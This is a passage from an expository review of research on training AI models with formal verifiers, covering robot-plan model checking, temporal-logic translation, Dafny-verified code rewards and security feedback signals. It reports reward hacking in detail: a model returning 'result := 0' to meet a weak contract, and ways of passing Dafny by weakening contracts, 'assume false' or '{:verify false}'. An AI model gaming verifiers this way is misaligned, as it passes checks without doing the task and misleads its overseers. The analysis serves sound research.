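When there is a stop sign and neither a pedestrian nor a car, the part before the arrow is true and the robot must not stop at the next step. The formula therefore forbids the stop that the sign requires. A misplaced negation would explain this. If the researchers trained with this version, they taught the model to comply almost perfectly with the wrong rule. A program that calls neither `velocity_publisher()` nor `stop()` would also meet all three rules, and Yang and colleagues do not report how often the programs completed their tasks.

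### When verified plans run one after another

A long task may need several programs in sequence, and checking every sequence would take a lot of computation. Ten verified programs make 1,000 sequences of three. Yang and colleagues therefore offer a theorem for safety properties, which are requirements that a run can violate only by doing something wrong at a definite moment. "Never drive at a pedestrian" is a safety property, while "eventually stop" isn't. A finite run that already contains a violation is called a bad prefix.

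The theorem assumes that each program satisfies the property on its own and that the handover from one program to the next is safe. A handover is safe if, when the run so far is not a bad prefix, adding the state in which the first program ends and the state in which the second begins does not turn it into a bad prefix. Under these assumptions, the combined plan also satisfies the property.

This works for rules about neighboring steps, such as the pedestrian rule above, because every pair of neighboring steps lies within one program or at the handover. It fails for rules that depend on steps further back. Suppose that once a robot has picked up a knife, it must never enter the playroom. The first program picks up a knife in the kitchen, and the second drives from the kitchen to the playroom. Each program is safe alone, and nothing goes wrong at the handover, but the robot enters the playroom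 with the knife a few steps later. The proof doesn't catch this because it assumes that nothing happened before the second program started. The rules in the experiments look at most one step ahead, so they avoid this problem, but a rule like the knife rule would require verifying the whole sequence.

### Revising the prompt and leaving the weights alone

*LAD-VF* uses the verdicts to rewrite the prompt. If a plan breaks three of 15 rules, its loss is 3/15, or 0.2. A second language model receives this feedback and proposes changes to the prompt. After ten rounds with 20 samples each, the prompt contains the accumulated corrections in plain English, so a person can inspect them.

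On test tasks, plans from the revised prompt met 86% of the rules on average. The ranking method from the driving experiment, which changes the model's weights, reached 97.8%. Adding hand-written examples to the revised prompt raised its score to 95%, while the examples alone scored 80%. It is unclear how many rules these scores cover, because the description of the experiment gives 15, but a later comparison lists three as the default and repeats the 86% for that setting. With ten rules, the score was 71%.

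The revised prompt did better than the fine-tuned model on unfamiliar robots. Both scored 90% on the outdoor robot the researchers had optimized them for. On an indoor delivery robot, the fine-tuned model fell to 63% and the revised prompt only to 88%. On a robot arm, the fine-tuned model scored 75% and the revised prompt 85%. These results are consistent with the overfitting to driving vocabulary that the researchers in the earlier experiment had expected. The evidence is limited, though, because each robot had only 20 tasks, and the listed rules numbered two for the delivery robot and one for the arm.

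### A learned check for rules in English

All these methods require someone to write each rule in temporal logic. *RepV* (Yang, Bhatt and colleagues, 2025) tries to remove that requirement for new rules. A language model called the interpreter receives a plan and a rule in ordinary English and outputs a verdict on whether the plan complies, with an explanation. RepV adds a small network trained to detect when the verdict is likely to be wrong.

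To train this network, the researchers generated 400 plans and wrote 15 rules, each in English and as a formula. For each plan they picked one rule at random. The interpreter checked the plan against the English version, and NuSMV checked it against the formula. An encoder then turned the plan and the interpreter's explanation into a list of 1,536 numbers. The network learned to compress this list to ten numbers, so that a flat boundary separates cases where the two verdicts agreed from cases where they differed.

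Yang and colleagues call the two sides "safe" and "unsafe" according to whether the interpreter's verdict is correct. Even a plan that runs someone over counts as "safe" if the interpreter correctly reports that it breaks the rule. For a new plan and rule, RepV keeps the interpreter's verdict if the point falls on the "safe" side and reverses it otherwise.

In one test, the new rule was "Always avoiding pedestrians", a rewording of the training rule "Yield to pedestrian". The interpreter classified a plan for crossing a junction as breaking the new rule. The plan's point was 1.10 from the center of the "unsafe" cluster and 1.25 from the center of the other, and RepV estimated a 97.1% probability that the interpreter was wrong. NuSMV then confirmed that the plan met the formula for yielding. But avoiding pedestrians could also mean keeping a certain distance from them, which the formula doesn't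 test.

RepV's verdicts agreed with NuSMV's in at least 95% of cases for simulated driving and an outdoor ground robot, and in at least 90% for a legged robot and a drone, without retraining. Each of the four tests paired 40 plans with five rules. RepV was up to 15% more accurate than the alternatives. However, the alternative that used only a language model to judge plans ran on GPT-4.1-nano, while RepV's interpreter was o1-mini, a reasoning model. Without a score for o1-mini alone, we can't tell how much of the gain came from the learned space.

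The researchers also used RepV to fine-tune the model that writes the plans. They trained one version to imitate 150 plans that RepV rated at least 80% likely to comply. They trained another with DPO on 200 pairs of plans, preferring the plan more likely to comply in each pair. On 160 test samples labeled by NuSMV, both versions had compliance rates 10% to 20% higher than the fine-tuned baselines. One baseline was trained to imitate all 400 generated plans, good or bad, and the other to imitate plans on which the interpreter was confident. The researchers did not include a baseline trained on plans that NuSMV had passed, a method the group used in 2024.

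The model checker NuSMV needed less than 0.1 seconds per plan, compared with about 2.5 seconds for RepV. When a rule has a formula, NuSMV is also more reliable. RepV is useful for rules that nobody has formalized, but its accuracy was measured only on rules with formulas, because NuSMV supplied the correct answers.

### What a probabilistic guarantee gives up

The 97.1% figure comes from another 400 labeled plans, the calibration set. RepV finds the cluster center nearest to the new point, at distance $d$, and calculates

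$$\hat{p} = \frac{\text{calibration points within } d \text{ that belong to the cluster}}{\text{all calibration points within } d}.$$

If 100 calibration points lie within distance $d$ of the center and 97 of them belong to the cluster, the guarantee is 97%. This is an average over all the points closer to the center than the new one. If the three exceptions are among the ten farthest out, only seven of those ten, which are at about the new point's distance, belong to the cluster, so 97% is too optimistic for that plan.

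A proof from NuSMV covers every run of one plan in the world model. RepV's figure describes how often verdicts have been right for similar plans, so it can be accurate even when a given plan is dangerous. It also depends on new cases coming from the same distribution as the calibration set, which may not hold for a new kind of robot or rule. The measured results on the drone and the legged robot are encouraging, but the theorem doesn't extend to them.

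The chance that every plan complies also falls as plans accumulate. If a robot runs 20 plans in a row, each with an independent 97% chance of complying, the chance that all of them comply is about 54%. If each plan is proven to comply, the whole sequence complies too, provided the conditions for joining plans hold. RepV gives a verdict, a probability and an explanation that may be wrong, but no counterexample.

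### Training a robot policy on recorded flights

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Logic-VLA*, trained a model that controls a robot directly, without writing a plan that could be converted to an automaton. They started from π0.5, a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and an instruction into movements. Their version also takes a rule as input, written as a formula in signal temporal logic, so an operator can change the rule without retraining the model.

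The training signal came from a monitor, software that checks a recorded run against a formula. The researchers recorded 3,000 simulated drone flights through warehouses and used templates to generate formulas that set limits on the drone's position and on time. The monitor scores each flight by how far it is from breaking its rule. If the rule is to stay below three meters, a flight that peaks at 2.5 meters scores 0.5 and one that peaks at 3.4 meters scores −0.4. The model first learned to imitate flights that satisfied their formulas. It then trained on about 13,500 preference pairs, each with a satisfying and a violating flight for the same task and formula, using a method related to DPO that aims for a fixed margin between the two.

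An extra penalty applied whenever the model became worse at reproducing the flight that satisfied the rules. Without it, training could widen the margin between the two flights by making both less likely, as long as the probability of the flight that broke the rules fell further.

The researchers also measured whether the drone reached its targets in the right order, which the formulas did not require. For formulas used in training, the results were:

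| Training | Flights that satisfied the formula | Flights that completed the task |
|---|---|---|
| No formula | 41.3% | 90.5% |
| Imitation only | 61.7% | 87.2% |
| Imitation plus direct maximization of the monitor's score, double weight | 78.8% | 45.0% |
| Imitation, then preference pairs (Logic-VLA) | 82.0% | 89.0% |

The second column is needed because the third method scored nearly as well as Logic-VLA on the formula but completed half as many tasks. A drone that already stays below three meters can raise its formula score by flying lower still, even if its target is higher up. Preference pairs only distinguish flights that satisfy the rule from flights that violate it, so they give the model less incentive to fly lower than the rule requires.

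With new numbers in familiar formulas, the share of flights that satisfied their rules rose from 50.0% to 74.8%, so about a quarter still broke them. With new formula structures, the share rose from 56.8% to 82.0%. Task success fell by no more than 1.8 percentage points in any test. All flights were simulated, and none of the formulas included people or other moving objects. A monitor's result also applies only to the flight it checked.

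### One instruction, two formulas

Someone still has to write the formulas, and an English rule often fits more than one. The Texas group has formalized stopping for pedestrians in two ways. *LAD-VF* uses □(pedestrian → ◇stop), and *Joint Verification and Refinement* uses □(pedestrian → next ¬publish velocity). The first formula, like rule 1 in the driving experiment, sets no deadline. A robot that drives on for two steps and then stops therefore satisfies the first formula but violates the second. A robot that sees a pedestrian and stands idle forever, without executing the "stop" action, satisfies the second but violates the first. If a formula supplies training labels, choosing the wrong one affects the label of every plan that satisfies one formula but not the other.

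Language models can translate English into temporal logic, and conformal methods can bound their errors. These methods run the translator on instructions with known answers, record how unsure it was when it was right or wrong, and use those records to set an uncertainty threshold for new instructions. *ConformalNL2LTL* (Sundarsingh, Wang and colleagues, 2025) builds a formula one operator or proposition at a time. At each step, GPT-4o answers the same question ten times, and the share of responses that give a particular answer serves as the confidence in that answer.

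For each calibration instruction, the researchers find the lowest share of responses that the correct answer received at any step, from either GPT-4o or a second model, DeepSeek v3, and subtract it from one. With 200 calibration instructions and a target of 95%, the threshold is the 191st smallest of these values. If the threshold is 0.6, the method keeps every answer that appears at least 40% of the time. If only one answer from GPT-4o remains, it becomes part of the formula. If several remain, the method keeps those that DeepSeek also supports, and if more than one is still left, it asks the user.

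For targets of 95%, 97% and 99%, the measured success rates were 94.4%, 96.8% and 99.2%. At the 99% target, users had to help with 4% of the formulas, compared with 36.5% without the second model. The guarantee assumes that users pick the correct answer when they see it. This may be optimistic, since in surveys by Greenman and colleagues even people with some training often made mistakes translating English into LTL.

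The guarantee also depends on whose interpretation counts as correct. One instruction in the dataset is to avoid region 5 until reaching street 4 while delivering a pass from a house to an office. With "delivery" standing for the whole errand, it could mean either of these:

(¬region 5 until street 4) ∧ ◇delivery

¬region 5 until (street 4 ∧ ◇delivery)

A robot that makes the delivery and then reaches street 4 satisfies only the first formula. Sundarsingh and colleagues chose that formula as correct because it matched what they meant, and they acknowledge that the guarantee may fail for a user who reads such instructions differently.

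The system in *SCP-NL2TL* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) can decline to translate an instruction. One language model turns the formula back into English, and another compares the result with the original instruction. The system also translates the instruction five times and checks whether the formulas are equivalent. It combines both checks into a score of how suspect the translation is, and withholds the formula if the score is too high. A separate filter rejects instructions that look unlike the calibration examples.

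This is needed because GPT-5.2, with 20 examples in its prompt, produced the wrong formula 48% of the time. An older model fine-tuned for the task was wrong only about 2% of the time, so some of GPT-5.2's errors probably came from unfamiliar conventions. Asking repeatedly did not catch every error. When GPT-5.2 translated an instruction into signal temporal logic consistently, the translation was still wrong 37.5% of the time. The benchmark also contains 114 instructions with conflicting reference formulas, and no score based on the wording alone can show which formula the writer meant.

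Wang and colleagues prove that, with a risk budget of 10%, on average at most 10% of all instructions lead to a wrong formula that the system accepts. Instructions it declines count as harmless, so the error rate among accepted formulas can be higher than 10%. For signal temporal logic, the system accepted 34.7% of instructions at this budget, so if errors reached the 10% limit, about 29% of the accepted formulas would be wrong. For LTL, GPT-5.2 made so many errors that no threshold could meet the 10% budget, and the system declined every instruction.

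## Programs rewarded for passing a program verifier

A model checker can search every state of a robot plan with a few sensor readings, but most software handles numbers and lists of any size, so a program verifier has to reason about all inputs at once. Several groups have trained language models on verdicts from Dafny's built-in verifier, which does much of the proving itself, so models succeed often enough to learn. In a 2025 benchmark that Tan describes, at least one model solved 82% of the Dafny tasks, compared with 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean, where the model has to write out the proof itself.

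### Contracts and what their proofs cover

A Dafny method, a named piece of code that other code can call, comes with a contract. The `requires` clauses state what must be true of the inputs, and the `ensures` clauses state what the method then guarantees about its result. Suppose a method called `Max` takes an array `a` of natural numbers and should return the largest as `m`. A programmer might write this contract:

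- `requires a.Length > 0` (the array is not empty)
- `ensures forall k :: 0 <= k < a.Length ==> m >= a[k]` (`m` is at least as large as every element)

The code goes through the array and keeps the largest number found so far. Dafny can't run this loop on every possible array, so the programmer adds a loop invariant, a statement that must hold on every iteration. Here, the invariant would be that after `i` steps, `m` is at least as large as each of the first `i` elements. Dafny then has to prove that the invariant holds at the start, that each step preserves it, and that it implies the `ensures` clause once the loop has covered the whole array. It also has to prove that the loop ends and never reads outside the array. If an automated solver proves all of this, the method meets its contract for every non-empty array.

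A rejection is harder to interpret than an acceptance because the code may be wrong, or it may be correct but have an invariant too weak for the proof. Training that uses only the verdict gives both cases the same reward, so it trains the model to write proofs as well as programs.

Acceptance establishes the contract and nothing else. A method that returns the sum of the array also meets the contract for `Max`, because a sum of natural numbers is at least as large as each of them. For the array [3, 1, 4, 1, 5] it would return 14. To exclude this, the contract must add that `m` is one of the elements. Tan expresses the limitation with two specifications, the given one and the intended one:

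$$V(a) = \text{verified} \;\Rightarrow\; a \models \varphi_{\text{given}}.$$

Nothing follows about $\varphi_{\text{intended}}$ unless the two agree.

A weak contract can also make proofs fail elsewhere in a program. To verify code that calls `Max`, Dafny uses only the contract of `Max`, not its body. If the caller needs the result to be an element of the array, the caller's proof fails, even though `Max` always returns one.

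### A model trained on Dafny's verdicts

For a master's thesis at MIT, Tan trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open seven-billion-parameter model from 2024. The tasks were programming exercises from the APPS collection, translated into Dafny. Each prompt contained an English description, a contract, sometimes a few helper functions, and a method with an empty body for the model to fill in. Tan used 618 tasks for training and 265 for validation.

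The model wrote eight programs per prompt. A program scored 1.0 if it compiled and Dafny verified it, 0.1 if it only compiled, and 0 otherwise. Tan trained on this reward alone, without the usual penalty for moving away from the original model. The run called the verifier about 200,000 times.

A model can also get a program accepted by weakening the contract, for example by replacing an `ensures` clause with `ensures true`. It can also switch off the proof with the statement `assume false`, because anything follows from a contradiction, or with the annotation `{:verify false}`. Software therefore compared the `requires` and `ensures` clauses with the originals and searched for `assume false` and `{:verify false}`. Programs that failed these checks scored 0.

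The average reward on the validation tasks was 0.022 before training. It peaked at 0.581 after 430 steps and ended at 0.539 after 500, when the average reward on the training tasks had reached 0.752. The model was still improving on the training tasks while getting slightly worse on the validation tasks, which suggests overfitting.

These averages can overstate the share of programs that verify, because programs that only compile also earn some reward. If a share $v$ of programs verify and a share $b$ only compile, the average is $v + 0.1b$. An average of 0.581 therefore means that between 53% and 58% of programs verified. The untrained model's average of 0.022 could mean that 2.2% verified, or that 22% compiled and none verified.

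### Returning zero

Tan then read the model's answers to five validation prompts, which the software had logged at each validation checkpoint. The answers soon became short and changed little from one checkpoint to the next. Many verified programs were one or two lines long.

In a task called Cowbell Packing, the contract required only `result >= 0`, and the model's whole program was `result := 0`. The program ignores its inputs and does not solve the exercise, but Dafny correctly accepted it because it meets the contract. The fault was in the requirement, as with the driving rule that let a car stop long after passing a pedestrian.

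Another task asked for the remaining area of a farm. Its contract required the result to equal `RemainingFarmArea(a, b)`, a helper function defined in the prompt as `a * b - a - b + 1`. The model called that function and returned its value.

Tan calls both cases specification hacking, but they do different kinds of harm. The cowbell program gives users a wrong answer with a valid proof, while the farm program gives the right answer if the helper is right, and a human programmer would probably have written the same line. The farm program instead harms training and measurement, because the model earns full marks for a problem that the prompt has already solved. Declaring the helper as `ghost`, which in Dafny restricts it to specifications and proofs, would have prevented the call, although the model could still have copied the formula.

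The checks for cheating could not catch either program, since both leave the contract unchanged and provably meet all its requirements. Tan also defines a "hack rate", the share of verified programs that alter the contract or use a forbidden construct. The cowbell program counts as a strict success under that definition.

Tan presents the inspection of five prompts, less than 2% of the validation set, as a diagnosis of how high rewards can arise. It can't show how much of the 0.581 came from gaming. If two of five randomly chosen tasks had weak contracts, an exact 95% confidence interval for the true share of such tasks would run from about 5% to 85%. Logging the same prompts at every checkpoint shows how the answers developed but adds no new tasks to the sample.

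A better estimate would take fairly little work. The original APPS exercises come with test cases, so researchers could compile the verified programs and run those tests as a held-out measure. The cowbell program would presumably fail. The difference between the share of programs that verified and the share that also passed the tests would show how often a proof accompanied a wrong program.

### Filtering the contracts

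Tan instead changed the training data. Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from late 2025, scored each task from 0 to 3 on how faithfully the contract matched the English description, how much of the solution it leaked, and how difficult the task was. The filter kept tasks that scored at least 2 for faithfulness and at least 1 for difficulty, and it allowed some leakage. It kept 1,149 of 2,334 tasks from a wider collection. The share kept was lowest for tasks from APPS, the source of the first run, at 196 of 677.

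The filter also removed tasks that were merely easy, so it doesn't follow that 71% of the APPS contracts were faulty. A language model's scores determined whether the formal requirements were good enough for the verifier to use, and Tan describes no human check of those scores.

On the filtered tasks, the held-out reward rose from 0.003 to 0.247 after 120 steps, then fell to 0.097 by step 150. The training reward also fell, from 0.197 to 0.090, so overfitting does not explain the decline. Tan takes the lower scores as a sign that the reward had become harder to obtain and a closer measure of real skill.

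Alternatively, by the end of the run the model may have fallen back on programs that compile but never verify, which earned a small, certain reward. If nearly all its programs were of this kind, it would score just under 0.1, which matches both final averages. Tan found that the reward for compiling had encouraged such templates in the first run. The thesis later calls the final score a verified pass rate of 9.7%, but if programs that only compiled still earned 0.1, the true rate could be anywhere from zero to 9.7%.

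The drop from 0.539 to 0.097 also can't measure how much gaming the filter removed, because the second run used different tasks, and the filter had selected harder ones. To separate the effect of harder tasks from that of reduced gaming, one could test the first model on the filtered tasks and see how much of its advantage over the untrained model remains.

The filter also made learning harder, because the model learns only from groups with mixed scores. If each of $K$ programs for a prompt independently passes with probability $p$, the chance of a mixed group is

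$$1 - p^K - (1-p)^K.$$

With eight programs per prompt, the chance that a group contains both passing and failing programs is about 99% when the pass probability $p$ is one half, but only 8% when $p$ is 1%. Easy tasks with weak contracts had provided these mixed groups in the first run. Removing those tasks made each pass more meaningful but much rarer.

### Four attempts with error messages

Dafny reports which part of a proof failed, but Tan's training so far had not used this information. Tan next gave the model up to four attempts per task. After each failure, the model received the original problem, its latest program and the error messages. A program verified on attempt $t$ received a reward of $0.75^{t-1}$, which is 1.0 for the first attempt and about 0.42 for the fourth. Altering the contract or disabling a proof now carried a penalty of 0.5, whereas in the first run it had received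 the same score as a program that didn't compile.

The share of held-out tasks verified within four attempts rose from 5.4% before training to a peak of 32.5%, and was 31.1% at the end. Tan also reports a rise from 9.7% to 31.1%, but that compares a single attempt by the seven-billion-parameter model with up to four attempts by a newer 30-billion-parameter model. Tan acknowledges that too many things changed at once to attribute the improvement to the error messages.

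Judging by the logs, the model hardly used them. It solved 90 of the 320 recorded validation tasks, 87 of them at the first attempt and only three after a failure. In the training logs, more than half of the tasks that began with a failure ended in empty or nearly empty replacements. Much of the early progress came from learning the required answer format, with badly formatted answers falling from about 70% to 1–2%.

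Some repairs were real. In one task, which asked for the largest element of an array, the invariant was too weak for Dafny to prove the result. By the fourth attempt, the model had split the invariant in two, stating that the current value occurs among the elements examined so far and that none of them exceeds it. Dafny then accepted the program. However, regardless of the number of attempts, the 31.1% still measures how many programs meet the given contracts, and the filter had let some leaks remain.

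### Credit for part of a proof

Ma and colleagues used the error messages in the reward itself. They counted the proof obligations, the separate statements Dafny must prove, and gave a program credit for those it met. In code-writing tasks, `ensures` clauses had a weight of 1.0, preconditions of called methods and safe memory access 0.5 each, and loop invariants and termination 0.25 each. Suppose a task has two `ensures` clauses, four array accesses and one loop that must end. A program that fails only one `ensures` clause scores

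$$\frac{1.0 \times \tfrac12 + 0.5 \times 1 + 0.25 \times 1}{1.0 + 0.5 + 0.25} \approx 0.71.$$

One that fails both scores about 0.43. A pass-or-fail reward would give both zero.

The researchers fixed the number of obligations before the model started, so it couldn't raise its score by adding easy ones such as the invariant `true`. A complete proof earned a 2-point bonus, for a maximum score of 3. Altering the contract subtracted 1 point and forfeited the bonus, and making the verifier accept something without proof subtracted 3, so an attempt that passed by cheating never scored higher than one that failed honestly.

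With partial credit, the share of programs that verified rose from 66.1% to 93.5% on held-out programs from DafnyBench, a collection of human-written Dafny code. With a pass-or-fail reward and otherwise identical settings, the share reached 71.0%. Training the model to imitate the collection's own solutions lowered it to 53.2%. Partial credit helps when most attempts fail, but it does not fix a weak contract, so `result := 0` would still earn the full 3 points for Cowbell Packing.

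Ma and colleagues also ran an experiment comparing proofs with tests. Each task was a reported fault in a widely used Python project. The model had to write a small Python program that captured the required behavior, prove it correct, and write a patch for the project itself. The patch then had to pass the project's own tests, which the model never saw. After training, the small program passed verification for 88.1% of held-out faults, but only 72.5% of the patches passed the tests. Some patches therefore failed even though the accompanying program had a complete proof, because the verifier does not check the patch.

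Training had raised the patch figure from 59.6%, so both skills improved in this run, where a second model trained only to write proof annotations helped the first. In a run without that helper, the share of verified programs rose from 84.4% to 89.9%, but the patches showed no statistically reliable improvement. A rising verification rate is therefore weak evidence that the software people will run is getting better.

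### Rewarding contracts that exclude wrong outputs

In the work described so far, people or earlier software supplied the contracts and the model wrote the programs. In *SpecRL* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the model instead receives a finished program and writes its contract and loop invariants. A reward for passing the verifier is useless on its own here, because the model can earn it by writing `ensures true`, a contract that every program meets.

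*Re:Form* (2025) had already added a comparison with a reference contract. Dafny checked two logical implications to establish whether the model's contract was at least as strong as the one in the dataset. Once a contract passes, strengthening it further earns no more reward, so the reward can't train the model to write contracts stronger than the reference.

Huang and colleagues instead tested each contract on outputs that the program can't produce. A language model proposed inputs, software ran the program to get the real outputs, and the language model replaced those with plausible wrong ones. These are four such tests for a version of `Max` that returns −1 for an empty array:

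| Input | Real output | Wrong output | Does the weak contract exclude it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| [3, 1, 4, 1, 5] | 5 | 14 | No |
| [3, 1, 4, 1, 5] | 5 | 100 | No |
| [3, 1, 4, 1, 5] | 5 | 3 | Yes |
| [ ] | −1 | 99 | No |

The weak contract, which has the two clauses given earlier, excludes one of the four wrong outputs. It allows 14 and 100 because both are at least as large as every element, and 99 because its `requires` clause leaves out the empty array. A contract that also requires the result to be an element of the array when the array is non-empty excludes three. To exclude all four, the contract must specify that the result for an empty array is −1.

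A contract earned 0.05 if software could extract it from the answer, 0.15 more if the program compiled with it, 0.30 more if Dafny verified the program, and up to 0.50 more for the share of wrong outputs it excluded. The weak contract for `Max` would earn 0.625 and the stronger one 0.875. A verified but empty contract would have earned 0.50, more than an informative one whose proof failed, so the researchers gave contracts such as `ensures true` no reward. They also gave no reward to answers that changed the program or used `assume`.

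They trained Qwen2.5 models of four sizes on 4,389 programs and tested them on 232 longer ones from programming contests. The results for the seven-billion-parameter model were:

| Training | Verified, one attempt | Verified, best of eight | Wrong outputs excluded, one attempt | Wrong outputs excluded, best of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 5.4% | 11.2% | 18.2% | 21.4% |
| Reward for matching a reference contract | 7.8% | 14.2% | 17.6% | 20.0% |
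| Reward for excluding wrong outputs | 10.4% | 16.8% | 24.3% | 27.0% |

Huang and colleagues summarize the best-of-eight results as improvements of 50% and 26% over imitation, which are relative gains. Even with eight attempts, the model produced a verified contract for only about one program in six. GPT-5.1, a much larger OpenAI model from late 2025, verified more programs with eight attempts (22.8%) and excluded about as many wrong outputs (26.3%).

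The last two columns also count contracts that failed verification. A contract can exclude every wrong output by excluding the right ones too, as `ensures false` does. When the researchers removed the reward for verification from a smaller model's training, its contracts excluded 29.4% of wrong outputs instead of 22.2%, but fewer of them verified than before reinforcement learning. The exclusion test alone is therefore as easy to game as the verifier alone, and the reward works because a contract has to satisfy both.

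A measure that was not part of this reward gives more independent support. Dafny could prove that 5.9% of the contracts, with one attempt each, were at least as strong as the reference, compared with 3.0% for the model trained to meet that standard. Both figures are low, but the gain extended beyond the kind of test used in training.

The search method `findItem`, which should report whether a list contains a given name, shows why a reference can be a poor target. The reference contract required only that a matching item exist if the result is "found". It did not restrict the result "not found", so it excluded only two of eight wrong outputs. The model trained on the reference wrote a contract that also required a match in first position to be reported. This contract was stronger than the reference and earned full reward, but it excluded only five of the wrong outputs. The model trained on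 wrong outputs wrote a contract that required "found" exactly when a match exists anywhere in the list, which excluded all eight.

Rewarding a model for writing programs that satisfy the `findItem` reference contract would be just as dangerous, because a method that always returns "not found" satisfies it. If the list contained recalled medicines, the proof would be valid, but the method would report every one of them as "not found".

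### Who confirms the intention

All these tests treat the existing program as correct. Huang and colleagues state that their measure reflects how tightly a contract fits the program, not any intention beyond the code. Suppose a bug made `Max` skip the last element. For [3, 1, 4, 1, 5] it would return 4, and the test generator could list 5 as a wrong output. A contract requiring the true maximum would fail verification, while one that described the faulty behavior would earn full reward.

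Each program also has only about 12 tests, and language models chose the inputs, generated the wrong outputs and judged whether the set of tests was adequate. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that a contract can exclude all of these wrong outputs and still be incomplete.

The same method could still have exposed the cowbell contract if the real outputs had come from a trusted source, such as the original exercise's test cases. Adding one to each correct answer would give a list of wrong outputs, and `result >= 0` would allow them all. The farm contract would pass because it fixes the result exactly, so detecting a leaked solution requires a separate check. None of the experiments described here screened training contracts this way.

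For many safety requirements, a contract also shouldn't exclude every output except the program's own. The contract for an insulin pump might set a maximum dose and leave the exact dose to other parts of the software. A test built from one pump program would count every dose except that program's as wrong, including safe ones, and reward a contract for forbidding them. The test should instead check whether the contract excludes dangerous doses. Someone with medical knowledge has to identify those doses, because running the program can't show which ones are dangerous.

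People are not reliable judges of formal specifications. Tan cites work that found that even experts make substantial errors when judging whether a formal statement means the same as the English original, and Siu and colleagues found that people tended to accept specifications that permitted failure. Concrete cases may be easier to judge. Software could search for an input and output that the specification allows, such as a list that contains the name being searched for, paired with the answer "not found", and ask a person whether that result would be acceptable. Researchers would have to test whether people catch more weak specifications this way than by reading them.

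## Secure code trained on four kinds of automated signal

Few functions in ordinary software come with a contract that Dafny could check, and even fewer have one that accounts for attackers. Researchers who want models to write secure code have therefore tried signals that are easier to obtain, such as warnings from static analysis, judgments from language models, and attacks on the finished program. In *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback*, Le, Jang and colleagues (2026) compared four signals, including their own, FALCON. Training on each signal made the code safer by that signal's own measure, but independent tests found no improvement for two of the four.

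### How FALCON attacks a program

Suppose a function is meant to return only files from a folder of uploads, and it appends the file name a user enters to the folder's path. If someone enters `../secret.txt`, the two dots refer to the parent folder, and a function that doesn't check the path can return a file the user should never see. Programmers call this flaw path traversal, and it has an entry in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalog of software flaws.

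A language model called the attacker looks for such flaws by writing probes, which are short scripts that call the function with hostile input. Here, a probe might put a file containing a distinctive marker just outside the uploads folder and then try to retrieve it through the function. The attacker writes five to ten probes per function and doesn't state what the function should return or whether the code is secure.

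A probe script can make secure code look insecure by opening the planted file itself and printing the marker, or by replacing the function with its own version. Software therefore checks each script before running it and rejects any that does either. It also checks the record of each run to confirm that the function under attack produced the evidence. On tasks from large Python projects, these faithfulness checks discarded 11.39% of 24,515 probes.

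The remaining probes run in a sandbox, which isolates them from the rest of the computer. Each run leaves a trace of inputs, return values, errors and side effects. One check detects crashes from memory errors. Then 21 fixed-rule detectors look for signs that an attack succeeded. The one for path traversal fires if the function read, wrote or returned the planted marker. When FALCON guides repairs, a language model judges the traces that these rules leave undecided. For reinforcement learning, Le and colleagues used only the fixed rules.

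A successful attack gives the developer a counterexample to rerun. A program that survives the probes may still be unsafe, because FALCON may have missed an input that exposes a violation. To measure how much the results depend on the search, Le and colleagues attacked programs that GPT-5.4 had written for 119 tasks. With GPT-5.4 as the attacker, one probe per task exposed violations in 20.17% of tasks, and 10 to 20 probes exposed them in 40.34%, so at least half of the programs that failed under the larger number of probes had survived the single probe. A weaker attacker, GPT-OSS-20B, never exposed violations in more than 16.81% of tasks.

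### Five rounds of repair

The 119 tasks come from *CWEval* (Peng, Cui and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that tests function and security together. They cover 31 CWE entries and five programming languages. Each task has both ordinary tests and attack tests. It also has a secure reference solution and at least one that works but is insecure. The prompts don't mention security. The held-out measure is the share of tasks where a program passes both sets of tests.

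GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote a program for each task and revised it in up to five rounds, using feedback from one signal. Its weights did not change, so this was repair rather than training, but a model can exploit a faulty signal in either setting. None of the signals had access to the benchmark's tests.

| Signal | How it judges a program | Gain by its own count | Held-out gain |
|---|---|---|---|
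| FALCON | Runs attacks and judges the traces | 33.3 points | 25.2 points |
| CodeQL | Applies static analysis to the source code | 5.0 points | 6.7 points |
| Language model judge | Reads the source code with a list of security criteria | 16.0 points | 0 |
| Attacker-written tests | Runs attacks and compares the results with a model's expected outputs | 11.8 points | −1.7 points |

With FALCON, the held-out score rose from 61.34% to 86.55%, or from 73 to 103 tasks. The loss with attacker-written tests was only two tasks, which is too few to show that this feedback does harm, but it does show that the 11.8-point gain was not real.

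CodeQL, a static analyzer from GitHub, found few of the flaws, so the coding model had little to repair. However, CodeQL's results did not overstate the improvement.

The language model judge's feedback produced no net change, but its effect varied widely by language. It raised the held-out score on Python tasks from 64% to 88%, a gain of six programs. Over the same rounds, the score fell by four programs in C++ and two in Go.

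When an attacker model writes tests, it must specify what the program should do under attack. If it gets this wrong, the coding model changes correct code to match the mistake. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026), 61.9% of the tests that language models wrote to close gaps in existing test suites rejected the known correct solution, which gives an idea of how often this could happen. FALCON's attacker avoids this mistake because it never writes an expected output.

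### False alarms and missed flaws

Le and colleagues also measured how often each method gave the right verdict on programs that three OpenAI models had written for CWEval:

| Method | Correct verdicts | Secure cases flagged | Insecure cases missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| FALCON's fixed rules | 97.54% | 2.33% | 2.62% |
| Fixed rules, then GPT-5-mini for undecided traces | 98.68% | 2.73% | 0.17% |
| GPT-5.2 reading every trace | 87.99% | 23.92% | 0.18% |
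| GPT-5.2 reading the source code | 61.16% | 50.43% | 28.05% |
| CodeQL | 56.68% | 17.95% | 66.42% |

GPT-5.2 did much better with traces than with source code. A trace records what the program did on one input, but to judge source code, a model has to work out what the program would do on any input.

A false negative is a flaw that the check misses, and a false positive is a warning about secure code. In training, a false negative gives the model full reward for an insecure program, which makes the model more likely to write it again. A false positive reduces the reward for a secure program, and Le and colleagues worry that repeated false positives push models towards overly defensive code that does less of what users need.

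Suppose training gives a program a security reward of 1 if the check doesn't flag it and 0 if it does. With CodeQL's error rates, a secure program would get 0.82 on average and an insecure one 0.66. The difference is only 0.16, compared with 0.95 for FALCON's fixed rules.

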